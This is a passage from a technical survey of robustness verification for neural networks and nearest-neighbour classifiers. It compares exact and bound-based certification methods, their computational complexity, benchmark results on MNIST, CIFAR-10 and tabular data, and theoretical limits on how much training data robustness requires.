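Cutting the input box works well when there are few features. With 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. Verifiers for larger networks therefore usually split on a ReLU whose input has uncertain sign. In one part, the input is at least 0, so the ReLU returns it unchanged. In the other, the input is at most 0, so the ReLU returns 0. In the example, splitting on ReLU(s + 1) cuts the range at −1. Both ReLUs are zero on the left part. On the right part, the upper line for ReLU(s) is ⅔(s + 1), which gives the lower bound 0.5 + ⅓(s + 1). Linear bounds therefore certify both parts after one split.

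Splitting on ReLUs always ends, because a network has finitely many of them. Once every sign is fixed, the margin is an affine function on a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. But 100 uncertain ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of signs. Good bounds rule out most combinations early. Interval bounds take less time per part than tighter bounds but usually require more parts.

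A complete verifier can also use bisection to find the largest radius at which an input is robust. If that radius lies between 0 and 0.1, the verifier tests 0.05, keeps the half of the interval that contains the radius, and repeats. Ten tests narrow the interval to a width of about 0.0001.

In practice, a complete verifier may leave some questions open because users set time limits. Kaulen and colleagues write that, despite considerable progress, difficult cases often remain infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) goes further, saying that complete verification generally takes too much computation to be practical. That claim is too broad for small networks with certified training. On the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, a complete verifier proved many more images robust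 than linear bounds did.

### Comparing two stored points is easy

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, used geometry to certify networks exactly. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and computes one affine function on each. Their algorithm, GeoCert, finds the largest ball around an input within which the network's predicted class stays the same. A kNN classifier with the Euclidean distance also divides the space into flat-sided regions, so similar ideas apply.

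The altered inputs that are nearer to p than to q form a half-space, bounded by the plane midway between the two points. A verifier can check exactly whether a box lies inside this half-space, using the condition G > 2ε‖p − q‖₁ from the comparison of two distances. It can also check exactly for the Manhattan distance. The difference between two such distances is a sum of terms that each contain one feature, so the verifier can find the extreme value of each term separately.

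However, exact comparisons of pairs do not give an exact answer about the label. Suppose that k = 1, the input is (0, 0), and the stored points are red ones at (−2, 1) and (2, 1) and a green one at (0, 3). For an altered input (u, v), green is nearer than the left red point when v + u > 1, and nearer than the right one when v − u > 1. At a radius of 0.9, the first condition holds only near the top-right corner of the box, and the second only near the top-left. Both can hold at once only if v > 1, which is outside the box, so the label is always red.

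| Method | Certifies radii below |
| --- | --- |
| Dominance test on distance intervals | 0.32 |
| Exact comparison of each pair | 0.5 |
| All comparisons considered together | 1 |

For larger k, a verifier has to determine which sets of k stored points can be the nearest ones. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* describes the standard decomposition, called the order-k Voronoi diagram. It has one region for each set of k stored points, containing the inputs for which these are the k nearest. With n stored points, k(n − k) half-spaces define each region. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion regions, each defined by 4,975 half-spaces. Most of these regions are empty or far from the input, but the verifier still has to find the others.

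### One neighbour: a list of small optimisation problems

For k = 1, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* avoids constructing the diagram. For each stored point q with a wrong label, its method finds the smallest change that brings the input at least as near to q as to every stored point with the correct label. Other wrongly labelled points may be even nearer, but the prediction is still wrong. The smallest of these changes over all q gives the size of the smallest harmful change.

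Each requirement is a half-space, so each problem is convex. It is a quadratic program if the change is measured by its Euclidean length, and a linear program if it is measured by the largest change to a single feature, as for a box. The linear program minimises r subject to these requirements and −r ≤ dᵢ ≤ r for every feature i. In the example with the green point at (0, 3), the half-space constraints are v + u ≥ 1 and v − u ≥ 1, and the solution is the change (0, 1) with r = 1. There is at most one program per stored point, and each takes polynomial time, so the whole calculation does too.

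Solving every program would still be slow, because MNIST requires about 54,000 per image. The method begins with the nearest wrongly labelled points and uses a lower bound to skip programs that cannot improve on the smallest change found so far. For a wrongly labelled point q, this bound is the distance from the input to the farthest plane it must cross to come nearer to q than to the correctly labelled points. For boxes, the bound equals the largest value of G/(2‖p − q‖₁) over the correctly labelled points p. On MNIST, this screening left an average of 2.53 programs per image.

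The lower bound can also serve as a verifier on its own. It's sound but incomplete, and in the example it gives 0.5 instead of 1. On real images it was much closer to the exact value. Over 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the exact smallest change had an average Euclidean length of 1.491, and the lower bound averaged 1.370. On Fashion-MNIST the averages were 1.128 and 1.073. On MNIST, the exact calculation took 178 seconds for all 100 images, and the bound took 102.

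The 2019 paper presents its method as the first robustness verifier for nearest-neighbour classifiers. NAVe followed four years later, so its claim to be first is limited to applying abstract interpretation to kNN.

### Several neighbours

With two labels and k = 3, the prediction changes from red to green when two green points come nearer than all but one of the red points. An exact method can solve one program for every choice of two green points and one exempt red point. With 500 points of each label, that is about 62 million programs. For k = 5, each choice has three green points and two exempt red points, and the number of programs rises to about 2.6 trillion.

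*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* therefore gives only bounds for larger k. For each green point, its method computes the distances from the input to the planes that separate that point from the red points. For k = 3, it takes the second-largest of these distances, because one red point may stay nearer than the green point. It then takes the second-smallest result over all green points, because two of them must be among the three nearest. For any odd k, it takes the (k + 1)/2-th largest distance and then the (k + 1)/2-th smallest result. The calculation takes about the same time for every k.

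The upper bounds come from an attack that solves a few promising programs. On images of the digits 0 and 8, the average lower and upper bounds were 2.268 and 2.494 for k = 1, and 2.183 and 3.786 for k = 9. The paper calls both bounds tight, which is reasonable for k = 1, where the upper bound is 10% larger than the lower one. For k = 9 it is 73% larger, so the true robustness of those classifiers remains quite uncertain.

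GeoAdEx, the algorithm in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020), can find the exact smallest change for larger k by applying a search like GeoCert's to the order-k Voronoi diagram. It starts in the region that contains the input and examines neighbouring regions in order of their distance from the input. If a region has the same label as the input, the algorithm adds its neighbours to the regions still to be examined. The first region with a different label gives the smallest harmful change, because a straight line from the input to the nearest harmful point passes only through regions that are no farther from the input than that point.

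Suppose that k = 3, with red points at 0, 1 and 3, green points at 4 and 6, and the input at 1.

| Altered input | Three nearest points | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Red |
| Between 2 and 3.5 | 1, 3, 4 | Red |
| Above 3.5 | 3, 4, 6 | Green |

The search finds that the region from 2 to 3.5 is still red, moves on to the next region, and returns a smallest change of 2.5. An interrupted search still gives a sound lower bound. If this one runs out of time before examining the middle region, it has already proved that no change smaller than 1 is harmful.

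The tests covered seven datasets with a limit of 100 seconds per input. For larger k, GeoAdEx also has an approximate version that examines fewer regions. This version can find small harmful changes but does not guarantee they are the smallest, so it is an attack and cannot certify an input.

### A complete verifier for boxes

In 2025, Ranzato and colleagues published a sound and complete verifier for kNN. It divides the space around the input into hypercubes and uses a directed graph, which they call the adversarial proximity precedence graph. The nodes are stored points, and the edges record which points can come before which in order of distance. The verifier follows paths of k points that satisfy these conditions and collects the most frequent label on each path. The classifier is stable if the verifier finds a single label and unstable if it finds several.

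The three stored points that Fassina and colleagues used to illustrate NAVe show the advantage of working with orders. NAVe could not certify the input for k = 2. With exact comparisons, the graph has only one path of two points, (1, 5) followed by (8, 4), and both are red, so the input can be certified.

Paths also preserve the dependencies that vote intervals lose. In the example with k = 7 and three labels, one red point is always nearer than one of the green points, so any path containing that green point must contain the red one first. Red therefore wins on every path, and the search certifies an input that NAVe could not.

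A graph for the whole box would still be incomplete. In the example with red points at (−2, 1) and (2, 1) and a green point at (0, 3), green can come before either red point somewhere in the box at a radius of 0.9, so the graph allows a path that starts with green. Cutting the box at u = 0 removes this false alarm. In the right half, u is never negative, so green could be nearer than the right red point only if v exceeded 1, which is impossible in this box. The same argument applies to the left half and the left red point, so both halves give only red.

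Splitting the perturbation region into smaller and smaller boxes eventually certifies every stable input. Around any altered input there is a box so small that the distance order of two stored points can change within it only if they are equally far from that input. A stable classifier returns the same label whichever of the tied points it ranks first, so every path for the small box gives that label. Because the perturbation region is closed and bounded, finitely many such boxes cover it. Splitting can therefore make a kNN verifier complete, but this general argument gives no useful limit on the number of boxes. As with networks, splitting along every feature is infeasible for images, so an efficient verifier must split only where the order of the points could change the vote.

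Ranzato and colleagues report that their method is scalable and certifies significantly more inputs than earlier methods on widely used datasets. If it certifies an input that NAVe does not, NAVe's failure to certify that input is a false alarm.

### How the distance affects the difficulty

Complexity theory shows how far any exact kNN verifier can scale. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. To test whether a set is a sufficient reason, a verifier checks that the prediction stays the same across a box that has radius zero for the features in the set and no limit for the rest. For the Manhattan distance, a finite box is enough, because once a feature has moved past all its stored values, moving it further changes every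 distance by the same amount.

The following summary for boxes draws on their results for two labels and on the results for prototype classifiers in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022).

| Classifier | Exact certification over a box |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU network | As hard as proving that a logical formula cannot be true |
| kNN, Euclidean distance, k = 1 | Polynomial time |
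| kNN, Euclidean distance, fixed larger k | Polynomial time, but the known methods slow down sharply as k grows |
| kNN, Manhattan distance, k = 1 | Polynomial time |
| kNN, Manhattan distance, fixed k of 3 or more | As hard as for ReLU networks, if radii can differ between features |
| kNN, distance equal to the largest feature difference, k = 1 | NP-hard |

The exact test is particularly simple for the Manhattan distance with k = 1. To make a wrongly labelled point q the nearest, an attacker should move every feature towards q's value by up to ε, stopping if the feature reaches that value. Each step reduces the distance to q by the full size of the step and cannot reduce the distance to any other point by more. The resulting input is therefore the worst case against all correctly labelled points together, so the verifier needs to check only one input for each q.

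This shortcut fails for larger k, because the attacker must then bring the input close to several wrongly labelled points at once, and moving towards one may mean moving away from another. For the Euclidean distance it fails even for k = 1, because the best direction depends on which correctly labelled point must end up farther from the input than the wrongly labelled one. The linear programs handle that case.

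Limiting the total or Euclidean size of the change can alter the difficulty. When the classifier and the measure of change both use Manhattan distance, finding the smallest harmful change is NP-hard even for k = 1. When both use Euclidean distance, Barceló and colleagues solve the problem in time n^O(k) and prove that, under a widely believed assumption, the exponent has to grow with k.

Useful exact calculations can still be possible when a problem is hard in the worst case. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to compute explanations, including some that are NP-hard to find, in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. In one example with black-and-white digits, changing 13 of the 784 pixels was enough to switch the classification from "4" to "9".

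### Prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier returns the label of the closest prototype, so it is a kNN classifier with k = 1 whose stored points are learned during training. Exact certification is easier because there are no sets of neighbours to consider and far fewer stored points. Voráček and Hein used 4,000 prototypes for MNIST instead of the 60,000 training images.

The linear and quadratic programs can be extended by requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. This gives the attacker less room, so the certified radius can grow. The method first computes the simple lower bound, using only the nearest correctly labelled prototype, and finds the altered input that attains it. If this input is at least as near to a prototype of another class as to every prototype of the correct class, it is a counterexample, so the bound is exact and no program has to be solved. For box-shaped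 changes, this check made the programs unnecessary for 21.3% of the correctly classified MNIST images and 72.2% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

The remaining cases also required few programs.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Linear programs per image | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 4,000 | 2.75 | 1.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,280 | 1.43 | 0.9 seconds |

Computing only the lower bounds took 131 seconds for the full MNIST test set, or about 13 milliseconds per image. For changes limited by Euclidean length, the bounds averaged 1.96 and the exact values averaged 1.99. Without the limits on pixel values, the average bound was 1.86.

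Loose bounds can greatly understate the robustness of a prototype classifier. An earlier certificate set the certified radius to half the difference between an input's distance to the nearest wrong-class prototype and its distance to the nearest correct-class one. This is sound by the triangle inequality, since a change of size r can alter each distance by at most r. For one MNIST classifier and perturbations of Euclidean size up to 1.58, the classifier's designers had reported a certified accuracy of 34.4% with this bound. Voráček and Hein calculated that it was robust on 67.1% of the images.

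Voráček and Hein could also train on their lower bounds, because these are quick to compute. They adjusted the prototypes to increase the average certified radius, capping each image's radius so that a few very robust images could not dominate the average. The resulting MNIST classifier was robust on 85.8% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, compared with 78.3% for a 1NN classifier that stored the whole training set. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.3% compared with 96.9%.

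Certificates can be nearly exact even where exact certification is NP-hard. Voráček and Hein trained another classifier that measures distance by the largest feature difference. At a box radius of 0.3, their lower bounds proved 78.68% of MNIST test images robust, and attacks showed that at most 78.86% could be, which left 0.18% undecided.

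## Precision and scalability compared

No published experiment appears to test interval bound propagation (IBP) and NAVe on the same data. The available evidence is less direct and consists of measurements of NAVe, counts of the operations each method needs, and experiments that compare networks with other certified nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Which figures can be compared

Two certification percentages are comparable only if they come from the same data and use the same feature scale, perturbation region and measure.

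How much change a radius allows depends on how the features are scaled. NAVe's experiments scale every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.02 allows a change of 2% of the feature's range. If incomes in a dataset range from 0 to 100,000 euros, that is 2,000 euros. Adding one record of a million euros stretches the range, and the same radius then allows a change of 20,000 euros to everyone's income.

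Box certificates also give only weak guarantees against Euclidean changes. A box of radius ε around a 784-pixel image has corners at a Euclidean distance of 28ε from its centre, because √784 = 28, but the largest ball inside it has radius ε. A box certificate at radius 0.3 therefore covers some changes of Euclidean length 8.4, but it covers all changes only up to length 0.3.

NAVe's main results are for provable stability, which does not require the prediction to be correct, while papers on networks usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both provably stable and correctly classified. If a classifier is provably stable on S% of the test inputs and correct on A%, its certified accuracy is at least (S + A − 100)% and at most the smaller of S% and A%. With 90% stability and 70% accuracy, certified accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

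### What NAVe proved on nine datasets

Fassina and colleagues tested NAVe on seven datasets for stability and two for individual fairness. They set k to 1, 3, 5 and 7, used both the Manhattan and the Euclidean distance, and ran every test with intervals and with zonotopes. The stability tests used radii from 0.001 to 0.1, except on Letter, where they stopped at 0.05. All the tests ran on a rented machine with one 2.5 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory.

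The table gives the radius up to which zonotopes proved more than 80% of the test inputs stable for every k and both distances.

| Dataset | What it classifies | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian | Credit applications | 0.1 |
| BreastCancer | Tumours | 0.05 |
| Fourclass | Artificial points | 0.03 |
| Pendigits | Digits written on a tablet | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | Patients | 0.005 |
| Letter | Printed capital letters | 0.005 |
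| Satimage | Patches of satellite images | 0.005 |

Fassina and colleagues conclude that kNN is generally robust to numerical changes below 3%. This conclusion fits the first four datasets better than the last three. However, NAVe's percentages are lower bounds, so a low percentage does not show that the classifier is unstable. Fassina and colleagues suspect that the large number of stored points in Letter causes many distance intervals to overlap. kNN had the lowest stability on Diabetes, where it is also inaccurate, with about 70% of labels correct.

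Zonotopes usually proved more inputs stable than intervals, often many more. The one exception was the German credit dataset with k = 1 and a radius of 0.02, where intervals proved 85% of inputs stable and zonotopes 84.5%, a difference of one person. This was a practical example of the problem with squared distances, in which zonotopes use separate symbols for the same square.

The relevant results for certified accuracy use intervals with the Euclidean distance, at radii up to 0.05. On the Australian dataset at a radius of 0.001, NAVe proved every test input stable for every k, so certified accuracy equalled ordinary accuracy. On the Diabetes dataset at radii up to 0.005, stability was above 80% but certified accuracy was only about 60%. Most of that difference comes from inputs that kNN misclassifies, which a more precise verifier could not certify either.

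The exact verifier of Ranzato and colleagues certifies more inputs than earlier methods, so NAVe's figures are no longer the best a verifier can achieve for kNN.

In the fairness tests, two people count as similar if they differ only in a sensitive category and by at most ε in each numerical feature. The sensitive category was race in Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, and gender in the German credit data. With ε = 0, only the category changes and NAVe's result is exact. Averaged over the four values of k, predictions were independent of race for 64.7% of people in the Compas test set and of gender for 83.8% in the German test set.

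One-hot encoding may contribute to these results. When two people differ in race, two of their encoded features differ by 1 each, which adds 2 to both the Manhattan and the squared Euclidean distance. A numerical feature can add at most 1, so a difference in race counts as much as the largest possible differences in two numerical features combined.

NAVe uses this definition of similar people from earlier work on certifying fairness in neural networks. That work trains networks to be fair, whereas NAVe tests kNN without any fairness training. Differences between the two sets of results could therefore come from the training as well as from the classifiers and verifiers.

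Certification took longest on Compas, averaging about four minutes per input with zonotopes and the Euclidean distance. At that rate, 1,000 inputs take almost three days at a single radius. Fassina and colleagues attribute the time mainly to one-hot encoding, which turns 10 features into 370. NAVe also has to repeat the calculation for each race. Much of this time is probably avoidable, because most of the 370 features do not vary within a part of the region, and a fixed feature adds only a constant to each distance.

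### Counting the operations

If a network needs M multiplications to classify one input, IBP needs about 2M. M equals the number of weights in a fully connected network but is larger than that in a convolutional network, because each filter's weights apply at many positions in the image.

For kNN with N stored points and d features, NAVe computes Nd feature intervals. With the Euclidean distance, it squares both ends of each interval, which takes 2Nd multiplications. The Manhattan distance needs none. NAVe then builds a heap in about N steps and removes the nearest candidates in about log₂N steps each.

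MNIST, with 60,000 stored digits of 784 pixels each, is the example for both methods. Earlier sections used a small network with 100 hidden units, but the networks with the best certified accuracies are far larger. A typical one has five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels, followed by layers of 512 and 10 units. If the third layer halves the image's height and width and the other convolutional layers keep its size, classifying a digit takes about 114 million multiplications.

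| Method | Stored points or network | Multiplications per certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | Network with 100 hidden units | 159,000 |
| NAVe with intervals | 4,000 prototypes | 6.3 million |
| NAVe with intervals | 60,000 training digits | 94 million |
| IBP | Seven-layer convolutional network | 229 million |

By this count, NAVe takes about 600 times as much computation as IBP on the small network, but less than half as much as IBP on the large one.

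Ordering the points takes a small fraction of the work of computing the distances. For 60,000 points, log₂N is about 16, so taking out 1,000 candidates needs about 16,000 steps, and ordering all the points needs about a million.

With zonotopes, however, each comparison of two distances must go through the symbols for all the features. In the worst case, NAVe compares each of the first k points with all the others, which takes about kNd subtractions. With k = 7, that is 329 million for MNIST, on top of computing the distances.

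A network also needs training before it can certify anything. Suppose the small network makes 100 passes over the 60,000 digits, and computing gradients triples the number of multiplications in each IBP calculation. Training then takes about 2.9 trillion multiplications, enough for 30,000 NAVe certificates. A user who needs only a few thousand certificates would therefore do less computation with kNN, but a system that certifies inputs continuously would do less with the small network.

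Measured times depend on hardware and implementation as well as these counts. The published IBP times come from graphics cards that process many inputs together, while NAVe is a Python program that ran on one slow processor. Distance intervals are independent of one another, so a graphics card could compute them in parallel too.

Bounds on the smallest harmful change can be quick to compute for a prototype classifier with 4,000 prototypes. Voráček and Hein used such bounds to prove, in under two seconds, that their MNIST classifier was robust on 67% of the test images to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.58. Their exact method proved robustness on 73%.

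### Networks and nearest neighbours on the same images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* compares 1NN with a small convolutional network in an experiment where every pixel can change by up to 0.1. The results favour 1NN.

| Dataset and classifier | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack | Error not ruled out by verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
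| MNIST, 1NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The attack results show that the networks were fragile, so loose bounds alone do not explain their poor certificates. However, the paper mentions no robust training for them, and the verifier was not IBP. The experiment therefore compares 1NN with networks that had not been prepared for certification. The paper does not claim that 1NN is the better model, and notes that 1NN is too inaccurate for harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

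Certified training reverses the result on MNIST. The 1NN classifier was robust on 72.94% of the digits at a radius of 0.1. This figure is exact, so NAVe, as a sound verifier, could not certify a larger share for the same classifier, images and region. The IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues reached 91.79% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3, using only IBP for verification. A certificate at 0.3 also covers every smaller radius, so the network's certified accuracy at 0.1 is at least as high.

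This comparison establishes the ranking for 1NN with the Euclidean distance, but the size of the gap depends on the permitted pixel values. Voráček and Hein proved 1NN robust on at least 78.3% of the MNIST test images at the same radius. Their figure is probably higher because they required altered pixels to stay between 0 and 1. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and under this rule an attacker can only make them brighter.

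Classifiers with learned prototypes come closer to networks than 1NN does. The table below gives MNIST figures from Voráček and Hein. GLVQ is an earlier method for learning prototypes.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.3 | Certified at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1NN, Euclidean distance | 96.9% | 78.3% | – | – |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes, Euclidean distance | 97.3% | 85.8% | – | – |
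| Voráček and Hein's prototypes, largest feature difference | 94.69% | 91.19% | 78.68% | 65.58% |
| GLVQ prototypes, largest feature difference | 96.34% | 93.52% | 80.76% | 61.29% |
| Network trained with CROWN-IBP | 98.2% | at least 93.0% | 93.0% | 87.4% |

At 0.1, the best prototypes may be about as robust as the network, but they are 12 points behind at 0.3 and almost 22 points behind at 0.4. Loose bounds cannot explain much of this gap, because attacks on the prototype classifiers succeeded for nearly all the images that the bounds failed to certify.

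The ranking is different for Euclidean changes. At a length of 1.58, Voráček and Hein's prototypes were robust on 73.0% of the digits, while the best network with a deterministic certificate reached 62.8%. Plain 1NN reached 47.3%, less than most of the networks. Methods that certify a network by adding random noise to its inputs can do better at some lengths, but their guarantees are probabilistic.

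Prototypes also did better than a network trained to withstand three kinds of change at once: changes within a box of radius 0.1, changes of Euclidean length up to 0.3, and changes that total at most 1 over all pixels. Voráček and Hein's prototypes were robust to all three on 85.8% of the digits, and the network was provably robust on 79.2%. The network did slightly better on boxes alone, at 87.6%.

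On CIFAR-10, networks achieve much higher certified accuracy than nearest-neighbour classifiers. Networks trained with plain IBP reach about 56% at a radius of 2/255, while a GLVQ classifier with 1,280 prototypes labels only 48.6% of unaltered images correctly. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could not close this gap. The GLVQ classifier's clean accuracy is low because pixel distances are a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

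### Whether distances suit intervals better

Interval-based certification gives kNN a limited advantage over a neural network when distances are computed between raw features. Each distance interval is then exact, and a kNN classifier has no layers through which errors could grow.

The verifier can lose a lot of precision when it compares exact distance intervals. Suppose 500 pixels of a digit image are black in the input and in two stored points, and each input pixel may change by up to 0.1. Each of these pixels adds between 0 and 0.01 to both squared distances, so together they widen each interval by 5. The two stored points have the same values there, so these pixels add the same amount to both distances and cannot affect which point is nearer, but the interval test still counts them in full.

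The absence of depth also leads to poor accuracy on photographs. Voráček and Hein addressed this by measuring distances between features that a fixed neural network, AlexNet, computes from the images, which raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80.3%. They certified 40.5% of the images against changes limited by this learned distance, but not against boxes of pixel changes. Attacks on the pixels left at most 49% of the images robust at a radius of 1/255, 23% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. To certify such a classifier for a box of pixels, a verifier would first have to propagate the box through AlexNet, which would bring back the problem of depth.

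The number of comparisons grows with the number of stored points, but more points do not always make certification harder. Suppose an input has a single feature with value 0, the nearest correctly labelled point is at 0.4, and the nearest wrongly labelled point is at 1. With k = 1, the interval test requires 0.4 + ε < 1 − ε, so it succeeds for radii below 0.3. The true limit is 0.7, the midpoint between the two stored points. Adding a correctly labelled point at 0.1 raises the interval limit to 0.45 and leaves the true limit at 0.7, because the point at 0.4 is still stored. As the added point approaches the input, the interval limit approaches 0.5.

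More data therefore helps the interval test when the classes are well separated. When labels are mixed, new points with the wrong label also appear close to the input, and the classifier becomes less stable. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that kNN with a small k is inherently non-robust at inputs whose label is uncertain, but can be robust where the label is certain. Suppose 10% of the examples around an input are green and the rest are red. The more examples the classifier stores, the closer the nearest green one is likely to be, so with k = 1 a smaller and smaller change can turn the prediction green. A larger k helps by averaging over more neighbours.

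In high dimensions, even a large dataset leaves most inputs far from any stored point. If 60,000 points are spread evenly over the unit cube, the largest difference in any one feature between an input and its nearest stored point is typically about 0.002 with two features, 0.3 with 16 and 0.88 with 784. Real images are much less spread out, but precise interval tests and robust accuracy both still require near neighbours.

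### How many stored points are enough

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a number of training points that is always enough. They assume that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is correct and robust at a radius δ on all the data. If a 1NN classifier stores at least

37⌈1/δ⌉^d

independently drawn points with d features, its average robust accuracy at radius δ/2 is at least 99%.

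In the proof, the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any single feature. Two inputs from different classes must be at least 2δ apart, or their regions of radius δ would overlap and the robust classifier would have to give one input two labels. A stored point within δ of a test input must therefore have the correct label. If the test input changes by up to δ/2, that point is at most 1.5δ away, and every point of another class is still at least 1.5δ away.

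The same argument shows that intervals would suffice. At any radius below δ/2, the upper bound on the distance to the nearby correctly labelled point is below 1.5δ, and the lower bounds for all wrongly labelled points are above 1.5δ, so the dominance test succeeds. With enough data, 1NN with this distance is therefore robust, and the simplest interval method can prove that it is.

The number 37 comes from cutting the cube into M = ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of at most δ. Two points in the same box are within δ of each other, so a test input can be more than δ from every stored point only if its box contains no stored point.

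1. If a test input falls into a given box with probability p, the probability that it does so and that all n stored points miss this box is p(1 − p)ⁿ.
2. This is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718.
3. Adding up all the boxes gives a total of at most M/(en).
4. For n = 37M, the total is 1/(37e), or just under 1%.

The required number of points grows very quickly with the number of features. For δ = 0.2, it is 925 with two features, about 361 million with ten, and a 550-digit number with 784. But empty regions of the cube need no stored points, so M only has to include the boxes in which data can occur. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, which is why 1NN can be fairly robust on MNIST with only 60,000 points.

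Prach and Lampert also prove that some problems do require exponentially many examples. In their construction, every feature except the last is independently +1 or −1. An unknown rule assigns a label to each combination of these values, and the last feature is a tiny number whose sign gives the label. A classifier that uses only the last feature is always correct, but a tiny change can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier must use the other features, but it cannot infer the labels of combinations that are missing from the training data.

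With 60,000 training examples, 23 features are enough for this effect. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.4% of them. Once an attacker has removed the last feature, any learning method can only guess on the rest. Robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore below 51%, although a robust classifier exists for every rule.

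This limit applies to IBP-trained networks as much as to kNN, so it does not show that networks need less data. Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably improved the robust accuracy of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks may still learn more from the same number of examples when their design suits the data. For instance, a convolutional filter can detect an edge anywhere in an image, while kNN with pixel distances treats a shifted edge as a different pattern.

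More recent work gives the best possible rate at which the error can fall as the data grow. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study two-class problems in which an attacker may change an input by a Euclidean length of up to r. They measure how far the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error without attacks. The rate depends on how smoothly the probability of each class varies with the features, and on how common ambiguous inputs are. In a simple case where the probability changes at a limited speed and the share of inputs within t of a 50:50 split is at most proportional to t, the excess error in the worst case is of the order

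n^(−2/(2 + d)) + r.

Halving the first term takes 4 times as much data with two features, 64 times as much with ten, and about 10¹¹⁸ times as much with 784. No amount of data removes the second term. If a small area belongs mostly to one class and its surroundings mostly to the other, a classifier can ignore the area and make mistakes inside it. If the classifier follows the area's boundary instead, an attacker can push nearby inputs across it.

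Zhang and colleagues prove that no learning method can beat this rate over the whole class of problems, so the limit applies to both networks and kNN. They reach the rate with a different method, a classifier that fits a separate polynomial in each cell of a grid. Stronger attacks require larger cells, and in the simple case the cell width must be at least of the order √r. For an attack of length 0.01, that means cells about 0.1 wide, ten times the attack's length. The corresponding choice in kNN would be a larger k, although their theorem does not give a value for k.
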